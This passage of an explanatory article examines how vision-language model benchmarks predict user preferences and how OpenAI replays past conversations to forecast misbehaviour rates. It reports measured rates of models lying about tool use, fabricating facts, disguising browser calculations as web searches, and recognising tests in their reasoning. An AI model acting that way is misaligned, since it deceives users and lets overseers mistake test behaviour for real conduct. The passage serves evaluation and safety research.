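Gemini Pro Vision ranked joint fifth in the user votes but ninth with the judge. It and CogVLM gave the shortest answers in the table and lost the most when the judge replaced the voters. The judge may favor long answers even more than users do. But length may not be the whole reason, because the judge also spread strong and weak models further apart in general, and the arena votes covered requests beyond these 500.

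A judge might also favour its own answers. On VisionArena-Bench, GPT-4o as judge ranked itself first with 67.7, ahead of an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro with 66.2, although users preferred Gemini. When Chou and colleagues changed the reference model to Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini came first with 87.6 to GPT-4o's 86.8. Both differences are within the margin of error, so they are weak evidence for or against such a bias.

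### Predicting the platform the requests came from

WildVision-Bench has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the votes on WildVision's own site. Chou and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena's vision ranking of October 2024, using 16 models, and got 0.80. VisionArena-Bench reached 0.97 on the same 16. The formula for the rank correlation shows what this means in places on the ranking:

> ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

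Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. With 16 models, a value of 0.97 means that a model is typically about one place off, and a value of 0.80 means that it is typically about three places off.

VisionArena-Bench has an advantage in this comparison because its requests come from the site whose ranking it predicts. The task mix, wording and picture quality are similar, apart from the changes that curation makes. Both terms in the two-part formula should therefore be small from the start. The 0.97 shows that 500 requests and GPT-4o can largely stand in for over 100,000 votes on that site. This is useful to a developer who wants to know how a new model would rank there, but it doesn't show that either ranking would hold for people using Copilot at work or pupils photographing their homework.

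The 0.80 is better evidence about other users, because it comes from a site that supplied none of the requests. But the drop from 0.94 to 0.80 doesn't measure the effect of changing users, because the two figures cover different models. The choice of reference model doesn't explain the gap between the two test sets, since VisionArena-Bench did just as well with Claude 3 Sonnet, the reference that WildVision-Bench uses.

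Neither paper reports the reverse test, which would compare VisionArena-Bench with WildVision's votes. Five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the three Claude 3 models) appear in both sets of results. VisionArena-Bench ranks them in the same order as WildVision's voters, except that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Opus swap places. The correlation is 0.90, but five models are far too few to establish how well the benchmark reproduces those votes.

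*Copilot Arena* (2025), a study of programmers, suggests that votes may not carry over well from one setting to another. It collected votes on code that models suggested to people while they worked. The resulting ranking of about ten models had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding, and of 0.1 or less with most fixed coding benchmarks. Chatbot Arena's votes matched the programmers' votes better than most of the benchmarks did, but still only roughly, even though both groups were judging code. The study didn't involve images.

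### How a wide range of models raises the correlation

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ in ability. Lu and colleagues list an arena rating and an MMMU score for 19 models, of which eight score above 45 on MMMU and 11 score below. The correlations with arena rating in this table are calculated from their published results.

| Test | All 19 models | 8 stronger models | 11 weaker models |
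|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| WildVision-Bench | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Although MMMU consists of exam questions, it seems to predict users' preferences quite well across all 19 models, with a correlation of 0.81. Most of that correlation comes from separating the strong group from the weak one. A test that ranked the eight stronger models above the other 11, but ordered the models within each group at random, would still have an average correlation of about 0.72.

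MMMU was probably too hard to separate the weaker models, whose scores run only from 30.6 to 38.2, not far above random guessing. The correlation of 0.22 is also very uncertain, because with only 11 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Removing CogVLM, which was second from last on MMMU but did best of the 11 with users, raises the correlation to 0.51.

Some of the arena ratings are also uncertain. Idefics2 had only 100 battles, so its rating could be off by roughly 70 points in either direction, enough to move it several places. But noise in the votes would lower the correlation for any test, and WildVision-Bench still reaches 0.85 on the same 11 models, so most of the difference between the two tests must come from the tests themselves. WildVision-Bench both uses requests from the same site and has a judge that compares whole answers, as voters do, so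 it isn't clear which of these helps more.

A correlation across all models can therefore greatly overstate how well a test ranks a few similar ones, and that ranking is usually what someone choosing a model needs.

### Fixed benchmarks and votes since 2025

Newer comparisons have the same weakness. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 1.000 between its fixed benchmark and Arena's vision ranking. Models describe 1,038 detailed images, and the benchmark checks each description against an average of about ten facts, about four of which are essential. A description that gets any essential fact wrong scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the non-essential facts that it gets right.

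The correlation covers only five models, with very different scores: GPT-5.4 (60.8), Kimi K2.6 (51.8), MiMo-V2.5 (45.7), Qwen3-VL-235B (41.9) and GPT-4o (12.6). A random ordering would match the users' ranking exactly only once in 120 tries, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the match. Two older captioning benchmarks reproduced the users' ratings of these models less well, and on one of them, DOCCI, models that users rated very differently got nearly equal scores. The strict scoring may therefore be a real improvement.

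But more than five of the 25 models that Wei and colleagues tested were on the vision ranking. Arena had also added Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B by February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B score between 59.8 and 61.6 on the benchmark, so including them would have made the test much harder.

It is also a little surprising that a captioning test predicts this ranking, since users send the vision arena requests ranging from homework to stories. Arena publishes separate rankings for these categories, using the same method on only the relevant conversations. Comparing the benchmark with each ranking would show whether the benchmark predicts preferences for captions in particular or mostly reflects general ability.

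For models that generate images, agreement with votes looks weaker. *MMMG* (2025) compared its benchmark with arena votes for nine image generators and found a rank correlation of 0.56, higher than for the three older benchmarks it tested. With only nine models, about 6% of random orderings would match the votes at least as closely.

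## Whose use a dataset represents

VisionArena-Bench reproduces the votes on its own site almost exactly. This helps someone choose a model for other people only if those people make requests similar to those of the site's users. When estimating a model's average score, a set of requests represents a particular population if samples drawn the same way would, on average, give the score the model gets on all of that population's requests.

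"Real users" is too broad to identify a population, unlike "image requests from consumer Copilot accounts in August and September 2024". Real users include a pupil photographing homework, a blind shopper checking a label and a marketing team looking for its logo, and no single mix of their requests is right for everyone.

Between having a question about a picture and appearing in a dataset, a request has to get through several steps, and some kinds get through more easily than others. If kind k makes up a share P of the population's requests and has a chance r of getting through every step, its share of the dataset is:

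> S_k = (P_k × r_k) ÷ Σ (P_j × r_j)

Suppose 20% of people's image requests are medical, 10% are about memes and 70% are about other things. If a dataset captures 5 of every 10,000 medical requests, 45 of every 10,000 about memes and 16 of every 10,000 others, medical requests make up 6% of the dataset instead of 20%, and meme requests make up 27% instead of 10%. Capturing ten times as many requests of each kind would leave these shares unchanged, so attracting more visitors of the same sort makes a dataset larger but no more representative.

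### From a visitor to a released conversation

Chou and colleagues think most VisionArena users probably live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in science and technology. They inferred this from the languages and questions in the conversations, not from a survey, so the inference isn't independent evidence of why people asked those questions. For example, a school pupil asking about physics homework would look much like an engineer.

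The site's design also affected who came and what they asked. It was free and needed no registration, and people could ask about an image in the same window they used for text chat. Chou and colleagues believe the shared window drew image questions from people who had come for text chat, which may be why VisionArena has more coding and web design than WildVision, a site only for images. Users could discuss only one image per conversation, so they could not, for example, ask for a comparison of photos of two receipts.

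People's reasons for visiting matter too. The site's ratings come only from the battles, where homework and code make up a smaller share than in the direct chats. The direct chats are probably closer to the traffic a homework helper would get, but the released chat set has no preference votes.

In about 15% of the conversations in the chat set, or roughly 30,000, the image came from a "random image" button and not from the user. The button offered pictures from five existing datasets, including New Yorker cartoons, charts, scanned documents and paintings, but users still had to think of a question. Chou and colleagues left these conversations out of the battle set and out of their comparison of direct chats with battles. They don't mention doing so for their list of the chat set's main topics, which include explaining humorous images and identifying paintings. The button may account for some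 of the apparent interest in those topics.

Before using the site, people had to accept terms that allowed the operators to store and release their conversations. This probably put off some people who wanted to ask about a payslip or a rash, though others may not have read the terms. The operators screened the text of battles and of direct chats with proprietary models, but not of direct chats with open models, so whether an offensive request stayed in the dataset could depend on which model the user had picked.

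WildVision attracted a different mix of conversations. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4V to classify the subjects of conversations that users had voted on. Entertainment (mainly games, films and television) was the most common subject, followed by urban scenes, expert material and people. These counts cover about 8,000 votes, while the site had collected over 20,000 conversations, and people may be less likely to vote when they are busy with a real problem.

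The subject of the images affected the ratings. Reka Flash ranked seventh on entertainment images, 108 points behind GPT-4V, but second on expert images, 13 points ahead of GPT-4V. Both ranks are uncertain because Reka Flash had only 513 battles across all subjects. VisionArena's rankings also differ by language. InternVL2 26B was ninth overall, fourth in Chinese and fourteenth in Russian. A site with more Chinese visitors would have ranked it higher even if no individual's votes had changed.

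Of these sources, the Copilot study has the best claim to represent a definite population, because Ye and colleagues sampled conversations at random. But they excluded enterprise, educational and commercial accounts. The sample therefore omits a confidential spreadsheet uploaded through an employer's account, though it could include a similar one uploaded from a personal account. Its task shares describe consumer accounts, which probably include plenty of schoolwork and office work, but not in the same proportions as Copilot as a whole.

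| Source | Whose requests | Leans towards | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionArena direct chats | Visitors to a free site, February to September 2024 | Homework, code, diagrams | Faces, several images at once |
| VisionArena battles | Visitors comparing models on the same site | Captions, humour, creative writing | The same, plus images from the button |
| WildVision votes | Visitors who voted over 102 days, up to May 2024 | Games, films and television | Conversations without a vote |
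| Copilot sample | Consumer accounts, August and September 2024 | Explaining, writing, recognising things | Business and education accounts |

(All four are from 2024, and what people ask has probably changed since.)

### What reweighting cannot restore

Weighting the items can't make up for kinds of request that are missing from the test set altogether, and the missing part can matter a lot. Suppose a model averages 80 on the kinds of request in the test set, which make up 70% of the population's requests. If nothing is known about the other 30%, the model could score anywhere from 0 to 100 on them. Its overall average is then somewhere between 56 and 86:

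> 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0 = 56
>
> 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100 = 86

Adding more items of the kinds already in the set would make the estimate of 80 more precise but barely narrow this range. The evaluator has to collect the missing requests, make an assumption about them, or limit the claim to the 70% that the set covers.

Reweighting can also fail when the test set contains the right label, because it assumes that the items with that label resemble the missing ones. One WildVision user uploaded a medical image and asked, "what type of tumor is this?" An evaluator could give such items more weight to match the share of medical requests at a hospital. But someone testing a chatbot with a scan may already know the answer, while a patient may send a blurred photo and a half-remembered list of medicines and wait for the doctor to ask questions. Chou and colleagues say that medical uses, geographical uses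 and help for people with impaired vision are underrepresented in VisionArena, so reweighting for these uses would rely on very few items.

### Datasets built for one population

Another approach is to start with the people who will use the model. *VLMs-in-the-Wild* (Bandraupalli, Gajera and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLD, a benchmark for companies that analyse social media. The researchers all work for Sprinklr, which sells software for this purpose. They know what such customers ask for, but they also have an interest in treating Sprinklr's product as the standard for business use.

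Bandraupalli and colleagues chose ten tasks after reviewing a million public posts and the needs of large companies. The tasks include finding logos, reading text, describing people and spotting unsafe content. Their benchmark has 5,509 images, 1,889 videos and 500 extra items for the unsafe-content task. They balanced most of it by language, type of content and picture quality so that common kinds of post don't dominate.

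A company measuring how often its logo appears at a football match needs the model to recognize the logo. The company's software sends the requests and asks for the same structured record every time, so the model has no under-specified question to interpret. These requests look more like older recognition tests than Copilot traffic does.

The main results compare small open models using F1 scores, which penalise both missed items and false ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.54 for logos in images. After training on 2,000 business examples it scored 0.75, ahead of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B at 0.69. But the 7B model's separate reliability score fell from 0.97 to 0.85, which would matter to a company processing thousands of posts an hour. Video was harder for every model. MIMO-SFT-7B, the best small model on images without the business training, scored 0.71 for logos in images and 0.39 for logos in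 video.

ViLD's tasks and posts fit its population fairly well, but its reference answers are weaker. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model. If Gemini missed a logo, a model that found it would lose points. If the 2,000 training examples also had Gemini's labels, some of the improvement may come from learning to imitate Gemini's labeling.

*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers medical consultations, one of the uses that VisionArena lacks. The benchmark contains 5,620 real consultations in Chinese across 64 departments. In each one, the patient uploaded at least one medical image, such as a photo of a rash, a lab report or a picture of a scan on a screen. Many of the researchers work for JD Health, whose internet hospital handled over 180 million consultations in 2024.

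To turn a consultation into a test item, the researchers used one language model to find points where the doctor's next message needed clinical judgement, and another to check that the images mattered there. They cut the conversation at the highest-scoring point and asked each model being tested to write the doctor's next message. Doctors reviewed 200 of these points and accepted all but one.

Each item has its own list of criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the list, and doctors revised it over three rounds. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for good behaviour (up to 20) and negative for bad behaviour (down to −20). A response's score is the sum of the weights that apply to it, divided by the total of the positive weights, with a minimum of 0. If the positive weights total 20, a response that earns 15 points scores 75%, or 25% if it also makes an unsafe recommendation with a weight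 of −10.

On the full set, the original replies from JD Health's doctors scored higher than those of all 19 models, the best of which scored around 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the positive criteria than the doctors but also triggered more penalties. The doctors' lead over the best model seems small. On a sample of 200 cases, Opus 4.7 scored 50.7% and the original replies 50.3%, while other doctors with plenty of time and reference material scored 60.1%. The platform expects doctors to answer within about 20 seconds, so the original replies are a baseline for busy doctors.

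The scores also depend on the grader. On another 200 cases, a panel of doctors gave Opus 4.7's replies 59.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which graded the full benchmark, gave them 52.0%. The panel didn't grade the original doctors' replies, so it's unclear whether its more generous grading would have changed the comparison.

Removing the patients' images lowered the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points. The strongest text-only open model, GLM-5.1, scored 24.8, similar to what some of the leading models scored without images. A text-only benchmark would have hidden most of the leading models' advantage. The specialised medical models all ranked at the bottom, and those that could accept images gained less than six points from them.

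MedRealMM doesn't have the hospital's natural mix of cases either. The hospital's traffic is largely dermatology, internal medicine and paediatrics, so Zhou and colleagues limited the number of cases from busy departments and took extra cases from rare ones. This may have little effect on a model's average score, since Opus 4.7 scored between 51 and 58 in nearly all groups of departments, and any mix of those groups would give an average in that range. The mix matters more for the comparison with doctors, who scored 14 points higher than the best model in traditional Chinese medicine.

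The stage of the consultation probably matters more than the department. When the next step was to ask about the patient's history, the doctors scored about 70 and every model scored below 50. The share of such cases depends on which point the selection process picked in each conversation, and favouring earlier points might have widened the doctors' lead.

The researchers removed consultations in which the diagnosis depended on a photo of the patient's whole face, since hiding the face would have removed the evidence. Weighting the remaining cases by department can't correct for the missing ones. The patients were also writing to a doctor and might describe their symptoms differently to a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues say that their results don't carry over directly to other languages or platforms.

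### The case for ignoring frequency

Matching a dataset to any population of users may be the wrong goal. Suppose one image request in 1,000 is about a medicine label. A random sample of 500 requests has a 61% chance of containing no labels, so it is almost useless for finding out whether a model misreads them. A test of 500 labels would be expected to reveal about ten errors if the model misread 2% of them. Misreading a dose could also do more harm than writing thousands of dull captions.

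Current traffic is a poor guide to what models should be able to do, because people stop asking for things that don't work. Subject, wording and picture quality also vary together in a sample of traffic, which makes it hard to tell which of them lowered a score. A controlled test such as WildDoc compares scores on the same pages before and after someone photographed them, so a drop can be attributed to the photographing.

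There is also a practical argument for designed tests, since reweighting can't supply kinds of requests that a dataset lacks. Designers can include every kind of request they think of, even those that no current user has sent. If the items are realistic enough, a hospital and a shopping site could then each apply their own weights to the same results. A sample of the shopping site's traffic couldn't be reweighted to suit the hospital if it had no medical cases.

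In *WorldBench*, Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) tried to cover the visual world in this way. They listed 2,000 visual concepts in seven domains with a language model's help, from crabs and hiking to shopping carts and supply-and-demand curves. They found one image for each concept, mostly through search engines, and preferred busy scenes to close-ups of a single object. Each image has one multiple-choice question with four options.

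Every question was revised until at least one leading model got it wrong, so the best score, 64.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, doesn't mean that the model fails on about a third of what people show it. The scores are more useful for comparing models and finding weak areas, though the selection may have disadvantaged the models used to test the questions. The table shows three of the 15 models, with the average over domains calculated from the published scores.

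| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | Qwen3.5-VL-Plus (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 62.0 | 55.5 | 56.3 |
| Objects | 60.7 | 53.8 | 62.8 |
| Scenes | 61.4 | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| Digital world | 71.4 | 67.3 | 58.9 |
| Academic subjects | 64.0 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Documents, charts and tables | 73.8 | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Agents (robots, games, web tasks) | 62.0 | 63.9 | 63.3 |
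| **Published average** | **64.0** | **58.2** | **59.3** |
| **Average over domains** | **65.0** | **59.9** | **59.5** |

Gemini leads GPT-5.4 in every domain except agents. GPT-5.4 could overtake it only if agent tasks made up more than about two-thirds of the mix, so for most populations the two models can be ranked without knowing the exact shares. Broad coverage has this advantage as long as the models' relative strengths on multiple-choice questions carry over to the requests people send.

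But whether GPT-5.4 or Qwen scores higher depends on how the domains are weighted. Qwen leads by 1.1 points in the published averages, which appear to count every question equally. If every domain counts equally, GPT-5.4 leads by 0.4. Both gaps could be due to chance, but neither way of averaging is neutral. Because each concept has one question, counting questions equally gives more weight to domains for which the designers and their language model listed more concepts.

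Visual diversity isn't a neutral standard either. Yin and colleagues measured it with embeddings from several image encoders. The ranking of image collections varied by encoder, and collections similar to an encoder's training data tended to score higher. With DINO v3, for example, the highest score went to ImageNet, which was part of its training data. In a separate test, 12 volunteers made 360 comparisons between panels of images, and WorldBench ranked as the most varied. This supports the claim that WorldBench is broad, but provides little evidence about which images matter.

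It's also unclear how much the added breadth changes rankings. Across six open models, WorldBench's scores had an average correlation of 0.94 with scores on three other benchmarks. Yin and colleagues point out that this was the lowest average of the four benchmarks, but it is still very high. The six models differ widely in ability, which tends to raise these correlations.

Anyone who wants a test to reflect importance has to say what makes a request important. If the aim is to limit harm, frequency comes back into the calculation:

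> expected harm = Σ (share of requests × chance of failure × cost of a failure)

Suppose medicine labels make up 0.1% of requests and captions 10%. Model A gets 5% of labels and 20% of captions wrong, while Model B gets 20% of labels and 10% of captions wrong. Model A does less harm overall if a misread label is more than about 67 times as harmful as a bad caption; below that, Model B does. If labels were a tenth as common, the threshold would rise to about 667 times.

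MedRealMM partly explains the basis for its scoring by reporting that doctors reviewed the weights within each case. But every case counts equally in the average, so a case of athlete's foot affects the result as much as a possible cancer. Scores also cannot go below zero, so a dangerous response may get the same score as a useless one.

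## Predicting failure rates by replaying past conversations

Calculating expected harm requires each model's chance of failure, which a ranking doesn't provide. A test can rank models correctly and still be far off on how often they fail, as it would, for example, if it inflated every model's failure rate by the same large factor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 produced hateful content for 15.9% of the prompts in a set that OpenAI had selected for difficulty, but in only 0.038% of its ChatGPT replies, about 420 times less often.

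Good forecasts of failure rates can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose two models fail 20 and 25 times per 100,000 replies, and the forecasts are 25 and 20, respectively. Each forecast is off by a factor of only 1.25, but the order is reversed.

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, try to forecast the rates themselves. Their method, Deployment Simulation, replays old conversations with a new model before its release:

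1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
4. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
5. Have a model judge label every reply, using fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
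6. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real replies and compare.

Both terms of the two-part formula should start out small, because the task mix and wording come from real traffic. The later messages must be removed because users wrote them in response to the old model. For example, a complaint about a wrong total makes no sense if the new model got the total right. The earlier turns still contain the old model's answers, so the new model continues a conversation it didn't start. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

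The main experiments use about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking served as the judge and checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. Honest mistakes, such as misreading a number, are not included, though OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a model's replies.

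### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common with the new model. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts.

But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses in the 13 cases were on extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Harder prompts could fix this. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of the remaining 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7.

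For exact rates, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. At that error, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The table shows five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
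|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, an increase that someone relying on the old rate would have missed. But it predicted less than half the real rate of fabricated facts and underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched the web.

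Replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other nine.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. The correlation is probably high mostly because some behaviours are common and others are rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for predictions from replay and 0.87 for predictions that reuse GPT-5.2's rates.

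The best evidence for replay comes from forecasts that Williams and colleagues registered after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved their software and registered new ones on 20 April. The March forecasts had a better average score than the difficult prompts, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). The difference was much clearer with the April forecasts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and the April result weakened to p = 0.047. They say that this last figure shouldn't count as confirmation.

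### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations to find the cause of the forecast errors. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any difference in rates, apart from chance, had to come from the replay conditions. Comparing this replay with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, showed the effect of using older requests.

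The largest errors came mainly from the replay conditions. Under perfect conditions, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between how their software and the live product generated replies, which they have since fixed. This seems plausible for calculator hacking, since a model can misuse a browser only if the browser works normally.

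Some of the error was already there for the old model. When GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, the harassment rate came out at 37.6 per 100,000, although the real rate was 56.0. An evaluator can correct for this by taking the old model's real rate and multiplying it by the change between the two replays:

> 56.0 × (36.5 ÷ 37.6) ≈ 54.4

This is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5 was. But the correction doesn't always help. For sexual content, it gives 81, which is further from the real rate of 110 than the original forecast of 92 was.

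OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) also compared one replay with another. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, or roughly 0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was only a factor of 1.2, so the replay conditions seem to have improved. But this check covers only disallowed content, so it doesn't show whether the calculator hacking problem is gone. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the method too much since then.

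Replaying past conversations can't predict how often very rare failures will occur. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT traffic, in a replay of that traffic and in purpose-built tests, including coding and maths benchmarks.

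| Sign | Real traffic | Replay | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. MMMU's multiple-choice questions would probably be just as easy to recognise. Real conversations sometimes look like tests too, because users try out a model's abilities or paste in their homework.

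Replay clearly has an advantage over invented tests here, but probably not over the difficult prompts, which also come from real conversations. The two reasoning measures cover only what the model writes down.

The result may not hold for newer models doing more complex work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the difference may be that Astra mentions tests more often in general. Comparing the replay with Astra's own real traffic would show whether this is the case.

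Coding tasks are harder to replay because the model needs files, websites and other tools that may have changed since. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the forecast is supposed to prevent. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation and a copy of the code from that time. In an earlier study with GPT-5.5, a judge that had to pick the real version from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For Astra, the figure was 42.6%, so the simulation was somewhat easier to spot.

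### Old conversations and current traffic

Replay assumes that people will ask the new model roughly what they asked the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replayed requests were about 6 to 15 weeks older than the real traffic, and the resulting errors were fairly small. The errors could be much larger after a major new feature is released, since old conversations contain no requests that use it.

Traffic also changes while a model is in service. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. For the behaviours that varied most, the change of model mattered more than the week. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, though updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may have caused some of the weekly variation.

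WildChat is a public dataset of a million text conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. To test the method on much older conversations, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the predicted failure rates with ChatGPT's real ones. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

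An error of 2.44 times is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old, but it is too large to rank similar models reliably. Successive GPT-5 models often differ by less than a factor of two in a category, so an error of that size can easily reverse their order. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outside auditors would also have to work without the models' private reasoning. The average WildChat error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 when the judge couldn't see this reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance.

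*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post, adds two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and uses a slightly different list of 19 categories, so its figures can't be compared directly with those in the paper. It reports that 95% of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. For a forecast of 10 per 100,000, that range is about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

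Sheahan and Carroll found far larger errors in six categories linked to tool use and longer tasks, including calculator hacking. This makes sense because WildChat consists largely of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. But the size of the difference is doubtful. They report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. They also report an average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures can't both be ordinary averages of the same errors, so a few very large errors may account for the 37.

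WildChat may be more useful for ranking models that differ widely. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge the replies of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models had also gone through Petri, Anthropic's audit with invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation doesn't show how often any of these models misbehaves in real use, because OpenAI has no access to its competitors' traffic.

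### What replaying images would take

None of this shows that replay works for uploaded images. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT conversations with file attachments because their software couldn't process them, and WildChat is a text dataset.

In OpenAI's later system cards, the July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol excludes multimodal conversations, and the September replay for Astra covers only coding tasks. Both cards test images separately, with a fixed set of disallowed requests that combine text and pictures. These tests measure whether the model responds safely, but not how often it makes errors such as misreading a receipt. The model safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) also lists tests with difficult prompts and images but no replay forecast.

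A stored photo is easier to replay than a web search in one respect, because it stays the same. But the company would have to keep the original file, with the user's consent, and process it exactly as the live product would. If the replay used a smaller version of the photo, the model might misread text it could read in real use. Replaying an old model's image conversations with that same model would reveal such problems.

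The judge would need the image too. A reply that gives a dose of 5 mg may look fine in a transcript even though the label says 50. Even a judge that sees the picture can make mistakes, and these distort rates more than rankings. Suppose Model A misreads 1% of pictures and Model B 2%. The judge catches 90% of the errors but also wrongly flags 2% of the good answers:

> Model A: 0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%
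>
> Model B: 0.90 × 2% + 0.02 × 98% ≈ 3.8%

The judge ranks the models correctly, but it nearly triples Model A's error rate and makes Model B look 1.3 times as bad as Model A when it is twice as bad. Checking the forecast after release wouldn't expose the problem, because the same judge would make the same mistakes on real traffic and the forecast of 2.9% would look perfect. The text results have the same limitation, since the errors of 1.5 or 2.44 times only compare one set of the judge's labels with another. To find the judge's mistakes, people would have to check a sample of the labels against the pictures.

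Follow-up photos create another difficulty. When a model can't read a blurred receipt, the user may send a sharper picture. A replay that starts from this second message includes a request that exists only because the old model failed. If the new model can read the first photo, users will send fewer of these follow-ups than the old conversations contain. Replaying only the first image message of each conversation would avoid this, but would also leave out follow-up questions that had nothing to do with a failure.

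Sample size might be less of a problem for image misreadings than for rare misbehaviour. If a model misreads something in 5% of image requests, 10,000 replayed requests would contain about 500 errors, and the standard error of the estimated error rate would be only 0.2 percentage points. Rare subjects, such as medicine labels, would still need a larger or more targeted sample.

VisionArena's conversations could be replayed to predict failure rates on images, as WildChat's are for text. They are from 2024, with only one image per conversation and no faces, so they would probably predict some failures much better than others. Only a company with its own image traffic could find out which, by replaying the conversations with a released model and comparing its error rates with those in real use.

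## Privacy in users' images and conversations

Replaying image conversations, or building a test set from them, requires keeping the images, which often show things people wouldn't want published. Someone who photographs a letter to have it translated also uploads the name and address at the top. A picture of a broken lamp may also show the rest of the living room and a child on the sofa. Text chats can be just as personal, but in those users share only what they type or paste.

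### What photographs show

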